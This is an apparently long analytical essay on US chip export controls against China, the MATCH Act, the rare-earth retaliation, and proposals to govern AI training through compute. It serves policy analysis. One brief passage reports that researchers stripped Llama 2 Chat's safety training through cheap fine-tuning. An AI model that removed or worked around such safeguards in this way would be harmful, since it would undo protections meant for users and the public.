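China's toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching and deposition. The trade press estimates that Chinese-made tools accounted for about 35% of the equipment in China's chip factories in 2025, up from 25% the year before, with higher shares in those two steps. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials now expected at least half the equipment in any new production line to be Chinese before they would approve the line, though they relaxed this for advanced lines where no suitable Chinese machine existed. It also reported that Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, was testing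 its etching machines on one of SMIC's 7 nm lines.

These averages hide differences between types of machine. A factory can buy Chinese machines for most steps and still depend on ASML for the one that limits how small the features on its chips can be. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, that was comparable to a model ASML had sold since about 2008. Such a machine usually needs years of adjustment before a factory can rely on it for production.

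China's effort to build EUV machines is less advanced, though it is further along than many outsiders had assumed. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The team had used parts from older ASML machines and was struggling to match the precision mirrors that ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

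Even if a Chinese prototype produced a working chip, it would not yet be a practical substitute for ASML's machines. ASML delivered 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Its customers run their machines almost continuously, so a Chinese equivalent would have to print thousands of wafers a day reliably. In 2021, Khan forecast that China was very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, a period that runs until 2031.

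### The Netherlands and Japan join

The Dutch government stopped sales of ASML's EUV machines to China in 2019 by letting the company's export licence lapse after American lobbying. The United States acted alone when it issued its October 2022 rules, so ASML was still free to sell DUV machines to China.

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and covered 23 types of equipment, including cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography machines, but didn't name China. The Dutch controls took effect in September and covered ASML's more precise immersion DUV machines, though ASML could deliver some of these until the end of the year under existing licences. Older immersion machines stayed outside the Dutch rules. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over some of them if they were going to an advanced Chinese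 factory, and the Dutch government took over that licensing a year later.

This gave Chinese factories ample warning, and they used it to buy machines. In the first quarter of 2024, China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales. Many of the machines went to factories making ordinary chips, but a machine can stay in use for decades, and a company with several factories can move it from one to another.

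The United States rewarded the Netherlands and Japan for joining. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rules to more equipment in December 2024, it exempted them and other countries with comparable controls. BIS was relying on the two governments to keep pace with American controls. The main complaint in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a June 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, is that they did not do so on servicing. American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, even where selling the same machine today would be illegal. Both companies keep staff in the factories to do this work.

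### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is Congress's attempt to close these gaps. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill with members of both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led the companion bill in the Senate (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026).

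The original bill would have banned DUV lithography exports to all of China and restricted five Chinese companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The five were SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the foundry Hua Hong. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that the bill's supporters wanted to stop such companies from buying a machine for an old factory and later moving it to an advanced one. A rule that applies to individual factories cannot prevent this without repeated inspections.

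Baumgartner then offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It defines "key chokepoint" equipment as any machine or component that US law can reach and that no country of concern makes "in high volume and with capabilities comparable" to the market leader's. This is close to Khan's condition that a government should control only what China cannot make. Officials would have to review the list of such equipment every year, which would give them a chance to drop a machine once a Chinese company had caught up. But the text also sets a minimum list, which includes everything that the United States or an ally already refused to sell to China, and those items would stay on it even if a Chinese toolmaker caught up.

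The revised text would bar choke-point equipment from all of China, except for existing factories that foreign companies own and run. For three groups of Chinese factories, it would also block nearly any chipmaking item with an American connection, even one with the smallest amount of controlled American content. These are factories that make advanced chips, those of a few companies already under restriction, and those of China's own toolmakers. Including the toolmakers repeats the fourth layer of the October 2022 rules, which cut them off from American components.

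The definition of servicing is equally broad. It covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice, whether on site or remote, so ASML would need a licence even to help a Chinese customer with a fault by telephone.

The version now before Congress is milder than the original, in the view of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, whom Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote. He said that it would still bar American technology from several important tools that companies may currently export to China. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act*, gives its main terms:

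- Allies have 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. (The revised committee text had allowed 240, with a possible extension of 60.)
- If they don't, the United States applies its own rules to their companies' tools.
- Servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories requires a licence.
- Factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies are exempt.
- The rules expire after five years.

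The committee text lists several ways to apply American rules to a Dutch machine. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the whole machine through the foreign direct product rule. It could instead restrict what ASML does with the American components inside, or end the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan received in 2024. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the American ones could be lifted for that ally, but BIS would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

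Congress had not passed the act by 9 December 2026. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's view that the act was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. A few hours later, the House and the Senate each released a draft of the annual defence bill that included the act. Stan reports that both drafts contain the same export control language. The House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had no bill number yet, and the House could vote on it within days. Both chambers must still pass a common text and the president must sign it.

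### The quarrel with The Hague

Dutch ministers object above all to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and said it was unnecessary because agreements on chip machines already exist, according to ABC News. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the act goes "way too far", and flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, has said that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation. Stan reports that ASML told members of parliament the restrictions could backfire and provoke China to retaliate.

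ASML could probably recover much of the revenue that the act puts at risk. Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of the company's revenue, according to IO+. The investment research firm Morningstar thought the act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of sales there, compared with ASML's total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, but that demand elsewhere was strong enough for ASML to redirect most of those machines. Khan and Flynn made the same prediction about equipment makers in 2020. Servicing is harder to redirect because the machines are already in China.

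The act's sponsors answer that cooperation has had years to work. Baumgartner says that the act would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, and Representative Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, speaks of closing loopholes while "standing shoulder to shoulder with our allies". The sponsors also argue that it is unfair for foreign competitors to keep sales and service contracts that American companies gave up. ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income. Khan warned in 2021 that the Dutch and Japanese would want to see American companies give up sales too. By 2026 American companies had done so, and were complaining that their foreign competitors had not given up as much.

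How much the act would slow China depends mostly on servicing. ChinaTalk cites experts who think advanced machines would stop working within a year without their makers' engineers, but gives good reasons to doubt this. The engineers who service ASML's machines in China are mostly Chinese and would stay there, where any factory could hire them by offering a higher salary. Spare parts would be the harder problem. For example, the laser light source in a DUV machine wears out, and replacements usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply them instead, and unlicensed suppliers copy other parts.

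A Chinese factory could manage without Tokyo Electron's etching machines, though less efficiently, because Chinese models are nearly good enough. But it has no comparable replacement for an ASML machine that breaks down. The servicing rule would therefore have most of its effect on lithography, and a narrower law covering only lithography could give Washington much of the benefit while offending fewer allied companies.

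The United States has failed before to force allies to follow its export restrictions. ChinaTalk gives the example of 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and he withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would fare better because it follows years of negotiation and threatens only a few companies' profits, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply.

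However, carrying out the threat behind the act would also hurt American chip companies. If ASML defied an American order, the ultimate penalty would be to cut it off from American components. That would stop production of the machines that TSMC uses to make Nvidia's chips and Intel uses to make its own. The Dutch government knows this, so the threat is most useful if nobody has to carry it out. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon as further targets of the act, so Washington might have to confront Japan as well.

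### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China's first retaliation against chip controls was modest. In July 2023, shortly before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect, it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in optical equipment. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, one day after BIS published its rules on HBM and equipment.

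Rare earths gave China far more leverage. These metals go into strong magnets for car motors, aircraft and weapons. On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began to require licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. It then issued licences slowly, and in May Ford stopped a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets.

The two governments agreed to lower their tariffs that May. Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back rare-earth licences and blocked sales of chip design software to China in response. After further talks in London, it allowed the sales again in early July. Later that month it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker AI chip that it had blocked in April, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to the agreement on magnets. Design software, one of the four layers of the October 2022 controls, had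 become something that Washington could block and allow again in a trade dispute.

The Affiliates Rule led to the most serious confrontation. BIS announced it on 29 September 2025, and it applied to many thousands of companies. On 9 October China announced controls that copied the American method. A company anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and China would review applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. President Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100%.

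Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year and its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States for about as long. It kept the April licensing system but promised easier licences. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, halved its 20% fentanyl tariff, and suspended new port fees on Chinese ships. China got the Affiliates Rule suspended after six weeks by retaliating, without having improved its ability to make chips.

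Retaliation also hurt US allies. The day after BIS announced the rule, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner on the Entity List. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its products, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, has therefore recently faced the kind of retaliation ASML warned about.

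Other countries could replace Chinese rare earths in time, as CSIS argued, and the US government took a stake in an American producer in July 2025. But a refinery takes years to build, while a car factory without magnets stops in weeks. Denying China an EUV machine works more slowly, because it deprives China of chips it might have made several years later. A country may still win a negotiation with a choke point that its rival can eventually replace if the damage comes sooner, because elected governments have to deal with closed factories at once.

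The 2022 to 2024 controls on AI chips, machines and memory survived the truce, although Washington made exceptions for particular Nvidia chips. China's retaliation mainly secured the withdrawal of the newest and broadest restriction. It may also have discouraged new ones. ChinaTalk noted in June 2026 that BIS had not substantially updated its controls on chips and equipment since December 2024. But the administration wanted to sell more chips and may have had its own reasons to wait, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to fear of China. BIS was still willing to tighten some controls during the truce, as its remote-access rule of November 2026 showed.

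The first suspension of the Affiliates Rule ran out on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 10 January 2027. The bureau gave no reason and left the public's comments on the rule for later rulemaking. China made matching concessions the same day. It extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and did the same for 11 on a separate blacklist (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026). Both reports attribute these steps to trade talks held in September. A company that sells to subsidiaries of listed Chinese firms therefore has only a month's certainty, while Congress may be passing the MATCH Act. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to put the act in the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces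 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The act would make it harder to trade equipment controls away, since a president can suspend a BIS rule but not a statute. ChinaTalk argues that this would help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that the decision lay with Congress. It compares the act to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which kept diplomats from bargaining away arms sales to Taiwan. The comparison holds only if Beijing would accept that excuse. Beijing might instead use rare earths as leverage again to demand something else, such as lower tariffs or better AI chips. ChinaTalk concedes that a president could also enforce the law loosely.

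### The controls that have held

The EUV ban has held best. ASML has not delivered a single EUV machine to China, no other company sells one, and the Chinese prototype had not made a chip by the end of 2025. The Dutch government imposed the ban under its own law before any Chinese factory depended on the machines, so China had no stock of them to use and no existing business to protect. Beijing has also never got Washington to trade the ban away. Even so, the ban had a narrower effect than some supporters had expected, because SMIC could reach 7 nm with DUV machines.

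The HBM control is the next most likely to last, though this is less certain. Huawei stockpiled HBM before the control took effect, but by late 2025 memory was limiting Ascend production more than processors were. CXMT is a capable company that makes ordinary memory in its own factories, so the lead in HBM will probably be shorter than the lead in EUV. How long it lasts depends partly on the equipment controls, since CXMT needs foreign machines to expand.

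Keeping Huawei out of TSMC's factories also worked in principle, because it forced Huawei onto a foundry with worse yields and older technology. But TSMC still made more than two million dies for Huawei, because it checked who had placed the order, not who had designed the chip.

The DUV controls have been weaker because the allies joined late, left many useful machines uncontrolled and kept servicing the ones they had sold. Among upstream inputs, DUV machines are still where stricter controls could have the largest effect, because China needs them to make advanced chips and has no proven replacement. New restrictions on etching and deposition equipment would be less useful, because Chinese toolmakers are already close to their foreign competitors in both and would gain the customers they need.

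The Affiliates Rule did worst, although it addressed a real loophole. It affected thousands of companies in ordinary trade, most of them with no part in advanced chipmaking, and gave Beijing a reason to use its strongest weapon. A single agency had also issued the rule and could suspend it with one notice. A control on one machine from one supplier damages ordinary trade far less, so a government can more easily keep it when the other side retaliates.

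## Using chips to govern AI training

The bottlenecks that let the United States keep chips from China could also let a government see who is training powerful AI models and stop training runs it considers dangerous. Compute governance therefore relies on monitoring, known as the panopticon effect, at least as much as on denying access.

In February 2024, Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes made the fullest case for using chips to govern AI training. Not all of them wanted governments to adopt the policies they described, and they offered several only as ideas to investigate.

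### Why compute is easier to govern than code

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Compute has four properties that make it the easiest of these to regulate.

Large amounts of computing power are detectable. A leading training cluster has tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that needs permits, cooling and a grid connection. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts. But an outsider who finds the building can't see whether the machines inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing work unrelated to AI.

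Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip doing one job cannot do another at the same time. No one can keep others from using a published algorithm in this way. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is much easier to measure than the talent of a research team, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Few companies make the chips, which also helps. In 2022, data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the most advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a regulator could monitor them and leave almost all other computing alone.

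Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on each property:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Made by few | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Proponents of compute governance want to regulate training as well as use because of the low scores for a trained model. One copy of a model runs on so few chips that a regulator could not find every copy. Even one copy could do great harm, for example by designing a pathogen that somebody then shares.

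Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. He adds that once a dangerous model exists, a government cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

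### Seeing, steering and stopping

The four properties give a government three capacities, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing powerful AI. One way to get it is an international chip registry. The factory would give each AI chip an identifier, and everyone who sold the chip would record the transfer. Auditors could then check that chips were at their recorded locations and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing ones. Making unregistered chips would require a secret advanced factory, which is close to impossible to build. But nobody has settled how to mark chips cheaply so that smugglers can't undo the marking, and a registry wouldn't show what a chip is being used for. Cloud companies could supply some of that information, since they already bill customers by the chip-hour.

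Allocation means influencing who gets compute, and when. In the boldest proposal, a compute reserve, one or more governments would buy most of the newest AI chips at the market price and release them in stages. Every six months or so, the reserve's managers would judge whether safety work was keeping up with AI. If it wasn't, they might fill only half of each order placed since the last review and rent out the withheld chips for harmless work such as graphics. This would be expensive, because chips lose value quickly and the extra demand would raise prices. It would also give the managers control over the pace of a whole field of technology, a power societies rarely give to officials.

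Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. Most developers rent their chips, so a law could require cloud companies to refuse a very large job until the customer submits an independent audit of its model. It could also require them to cut off a customer that later breaks the rules. Officials would have to set the conditions, because cloud companies earn money by accepting jobs. More speculative proposals would design the chips so that a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it.

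Governments have tried only small parts of this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American, European and British arrangements have all relied on companies' own figures for compute use, with no independent way to check them.

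### How far chips resemble uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich it, slightly for power stations or heavily for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models, a few of which may be dangerous. Both processes are slow, costly and hard to hide, so an inspector has a chance to act before the dangerous product exists.

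The nuclear rules consist largely of record-keeping by national and international inspectors, who track who produces nuclear material, where it goes and how it is used. They watch enrichment plants most closely, because a country's enrichment capacity determines how fast it could make a bomb. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because only one company makes the EUV machines used to produce the most advanced ones. By comparison, each item on the list of sensitive goods kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

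The comparison between AI chips and uranium is flawed in several ways. A chip is more like a centrifuge, because it processes a material, in this case data, which can cross borders over the internet. Chips emit no radiation, so port inspectors can't detect them the way they detect uranium. Restrictions also have much larger downsides for AI, because a capable model has thousands of uses and enriched uranium has few.

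The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that a trained model can be copied, and anyone who obtains its weights can skip the training. People have known for decades how a nuclear bomb works, but the knowledge is of little use without fissile material. So chip inspections have to succeed before the first dangerous model leaks, while a nuclear inspector who misses a bomb design can still look for the uranium. The nuclear rules developed over decades, mostly in reaction to crises, and they did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

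### Watching everyone or denying one rival

Supporters of denial judge a cluster by its owner's nationality, so they would welcome a hundred thousand H100s in Texas but see the same chips in Shenzhen as a failure of enforcement. Under compute governance, the acceptability of either cluster would depend on whether inspectors could see what it was training. American laboratories would therefore also have to report their training runs, accept audits and sometimes stop training.

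Using chips to govern AI training only works if someone can keep track of the chips, and denying them to a country makes that harder. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country cut off from chips has a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American technology. Over time it might succeed, and the United States would then lose both that country's dependence on American technology and the ability to track its chips. Denial also encourages smuggling, and because smuggled chips have no formal sales records, even Nvidia's chips can become hard to track.

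China's own chip production is still small beside Nvidia's, but it could be enough for large training runs. SemiAnalysis estimates that China could make enough memory for 250,000 Huawei 910C chips in 2026. If each did only a quarter of the work of an H100, together they would equal about 62,000 H100s, enough for two simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each lasting a little over three months. Barnett argues more generally that the absolute number of uncounted chips matters, even if inspectors can see most of the world's supply.

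Denying China technology can also support compute governance. The EUV ban helps limit the number of factories that can make AI chips, which makes new chips easier to track. Denial therefore conflicts with compute governance more when it covers chips than when it covers chipmaking machines. Khan and Flynn's original plan, to sell China chips but withhold the machines, would suit compute governance better than the rules BIS adopted, because Chinese developers would depend on factories whose output other countries can count. Counting chips at the factory would still be of limited use unless China let someone check them after delivery.

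### How closely capability follows compute

Compute governance is based on the assumption that the compute used to train a model is a good guide to what the model can do. Developers have acted as if this were true. The compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, much faster than chips have improved, so companies must have been buying larger and larger clusters. Researchers have also found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows. These "scaling laws" are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

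Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the assumption on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + b × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

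The period term captures improvements shared across the field, the developer term captures what one company did better than others, and the remainder covers anything peculiar to a single model. Ten times as much compute adds an estimated 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69%.

Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model early in the period and 88% of the performance of the best model at the end, which had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Among less capable models, the relationship between compute and performance was much weaker. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, and the same company could train two models whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 40. A regulator can therefore look for the biggest cluster to learn where the most capable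 model will appear, but cannot assume that a medium-sized training run is harmless because of its size.

Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from the number of weights and the amount of training text. This formula omits the compute used to refine a model later and to run it after training. The omission is important because their result applies less well to models that owe much of their ability to either.

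### Better algorithms

If developers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute, a limit on large clusters will restrict less and less. According to Barnett, estimates of this progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the lowest rate, a run that takes 30,000 H100s today would take about 120 after five years, and at tenfold a year, one would be enough.

Sastry and colleagues reply that it matters whether the danger is relative or absolute. The companies with the biggest clusters can use better algorithms too, so the most capable models will still come from a few places that a regulator can watch. This is reassuring if the danger lies in being ahead, as when an attacker's hacking tools are better than everyone's defences, but not if it lies in a fixed ability, such as knowing how to make a pathogen, because that ability will eventually reach small clusters.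 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain from algorithms at about threefold a year and concludes that inspectors would have to watch a growing share of the world's compute, or start with a large share.

There is also some evidence that small developers have benefited less from better algorithms than the headline figures suggest. One well-known estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations and could explain less than a tenfold gain at that scale.

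Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gains to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The larger was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, which modern language models use. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other change was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Together, the two changes made up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

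So a developer with few chips gets only part of the benefit of a new algorithm. But the largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and the figures for large models are extrapolations. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured also shows that small models can improve quickly, perhaps because developers trained them on better data or on the answers of larger models.

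Finally, researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that limiting compute may slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the limit obsolete. This applies only to discoveries that need large experiments. Barnett thinks that a pause of more than a few months would also require restrictions on research itself. To enforce them, governments might have to track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Even these measures would not be enough if AI systems could do the research themselves.

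### Compute spent after the main training run

Developers increasingly refine a model after its main training run through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights according to how good its answers are. This can teach a model to reason at length before it answers, so its owner can get better results by using more compute on each question. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training can take very little compute relative to the improvement it brings.

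A rule that counts only the main training run will miss much of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute governance to date as "a governance of training" and argues that inference needs rules of its own. It cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called compute thresholds shortsighted partly because they ignore what developers can do at the inference stage. On this view, a threshold is still useful as a first screen but is not sufficient on its own.

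The objection weakens the case for thresholds more than the case for counting chips. Reasoning at length also needs chips, and as Barnett points out, if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, the work may only be possible on clusters that inspectors already watch. This argument applies to an attacker who wants to run thousands of copies at once, but not to one who needs a single dangerous answer and can let a few machines work on it for a month. Watching inference would also mean watching what ordinary customers do with AI, whereas only a handful of companies carry out the largest training runs.

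### Training in many places

In an ordinary training run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. The groups exchange updates after every step, so they need very fast connections, and developers have usually put them in one building. Newer methods let each group run for much longer between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that this can cut communication by a factor of up to 500. One model, INTELLECT-1, was trained over ordinary internet connections on machines that exchanged updates only every 38 minutes.

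These methods can be used in two ways. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips. Several start-ups are aiming for a version in which nobody is in charge, so no one could switch off the network from a single place.

Distributed training is the smaller problem for a regulator. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites over thousands of kilometres. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, about as much as a large aluminium smelter, and would be hard to hide. Epoch AI also expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they resort to distributed training.

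Decentralised training is harder to control but has far less compute behind it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that it is growing about twentyfold a year, but that these projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how developers can use compute but do not reduce how much they need.

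A developer could split one large training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, much as a money launderer splits up bank deposits. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Cloud companies could detect it only by sharing customer information, and the pattern is harder to spot if they share it infrequently. Another option is to limit the memory of uncounted clusters so that a large model wouldn't fit on one.

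### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model and trains a new model on the answers. The new model can gain much of the existing model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this with its models.

Distillation requires a capable model to copy, and someone must first train that model on a large cluster. Limiting compute can therefore still delay a new ability, but it has little effect once the model is on sale or its weights are public.

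The same is true of fine-tuning, in which someone adjusts a finished model with a little extra training. Researchers with one chip and $200 removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Some specialised models also take little compute to train in the first place. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance will miss small, specialised models and that other policies must deal with them.

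They also suggest that compute governance may affect when people get a dangerous ability more than whether they get it. Its value then depends on how governments use the delay, for example to improve defences against cyberattacks and new diseases. Barnett is less willing to rely on a delay. He thinks some changes, such as the discovery of better algorithms and the training of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse, and that no one may recognise the point of no return when it comes. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips before they decide whether to restrict AI.

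### Privacy and concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword" and spend much of their paper on its risks. Cloud records could reveal trade secrets and, if the rules reached small users, details of people's private lives. A regulator that held every laboratory's figures would attract spies, and a leak could tell rivals how much they would need to invest to match a new model. Hackers might use a remote off-switch to disable data centres.

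They also worry about who would control compute. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against their competitors. A government with power over compute could use that power to suppress dissent. They discuss a joint international laboratory for AI, modelled on the physics centre CERN, but concede that in the worst case an oppressive government could gain control of the technology through it.

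Their main safeguard is to exempt small users. Renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million when they wrote, so a rule set at that level would not affect students, university laboratories or start-ups. They would also use advance controls only for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, review the limits at least once a year, and let people challenge decisions in court. New technology might let a developer prove that a training run followed the rules without revealing anything else about it.

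Better algorithms threaten the main safeguard because they could allow a small cluster to train a model with a dangerous ability. The regulator would then have to lower the compute limit or let the ability spread. A lower limit would cover universities and small companies, making the system more intrusive while it also became less reliable.

### A treaty, a national lead or neither

People who support chip controls may want quite different things from them. For Barnett, the goal is an international agreement that could halt dangerous AI development, and the plan he describes has these parts:

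- Governments ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
- They move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
- They track new chips from the factory, so that only those data centres receive them.
- They restrict research that would make the limit ineffective.
- Each country lets the others verify that it is complying.

Companies could keep running existing models, as long as they were not dangerous. Barnett argues that countries would need much the same system to slow or steer AI development as to stop it, because a country that holds back alone risks falling behind. Policies that need less certainty, such as making companies liable for harm, could work without that system.

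Haydn Belfield, who co-led the 2024 paper with Sastry, has proposed four institutions, which Ansari summarises: domestic rules based on compute, an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies to develop advanced AI. Belfield sees the US export controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. The comparison is generous, since countries without nuclear weapons joined the nuclear treaty voluntarily and got access to civilian technology in return, while China never agreed to the chip controls.

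A treaty also needs verification methods that do not yet exist. Ansari assessed 20 technical mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into chips, were the least developed. Chipmakers might need up to four years to design them and another four to get them into enough data centres. Until then, rival countries could use a crude method that Barnett mentions, switching off their chips and letting foreign inspectors confirm it. Few countries would accept that for military data centres or for the services their economies use every day.

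For others, a national lead is the goal in itself. Jake Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead over China and said nothing about limiting American laboratories. Supporters can cite Mertens and colleagues, who conclude that no country is likely to dominate AI for long without better access to compute than its rivals. The Trump administration separated the two aims when it ended the reporting requirements for American developers within days of taking office but kept most of the chip controls on China.

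A third group distrusts central control of compute, whoever exercises it. Sastry and colleagues cite two such critics, Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, on the risks to privacy, economic growth and political freedom. The start-ups behind decentralised training, including Prime Intellect and Nous Research, are trying to make such control impossible. They had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, and want communities to own models that can compete with those of the largest companies. If they are right that the main danger is a few people monopolising AI, then a treaty body and a dominant America both contribute to that danger. But if the network had no off-switch, nobody could stop a model that turned out to be dangerous.

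### Licences for the models themselves

A government can also control the finished model. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS decided not to enforce, would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted the use of two models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the episode in detail, and several other sources confirm it.

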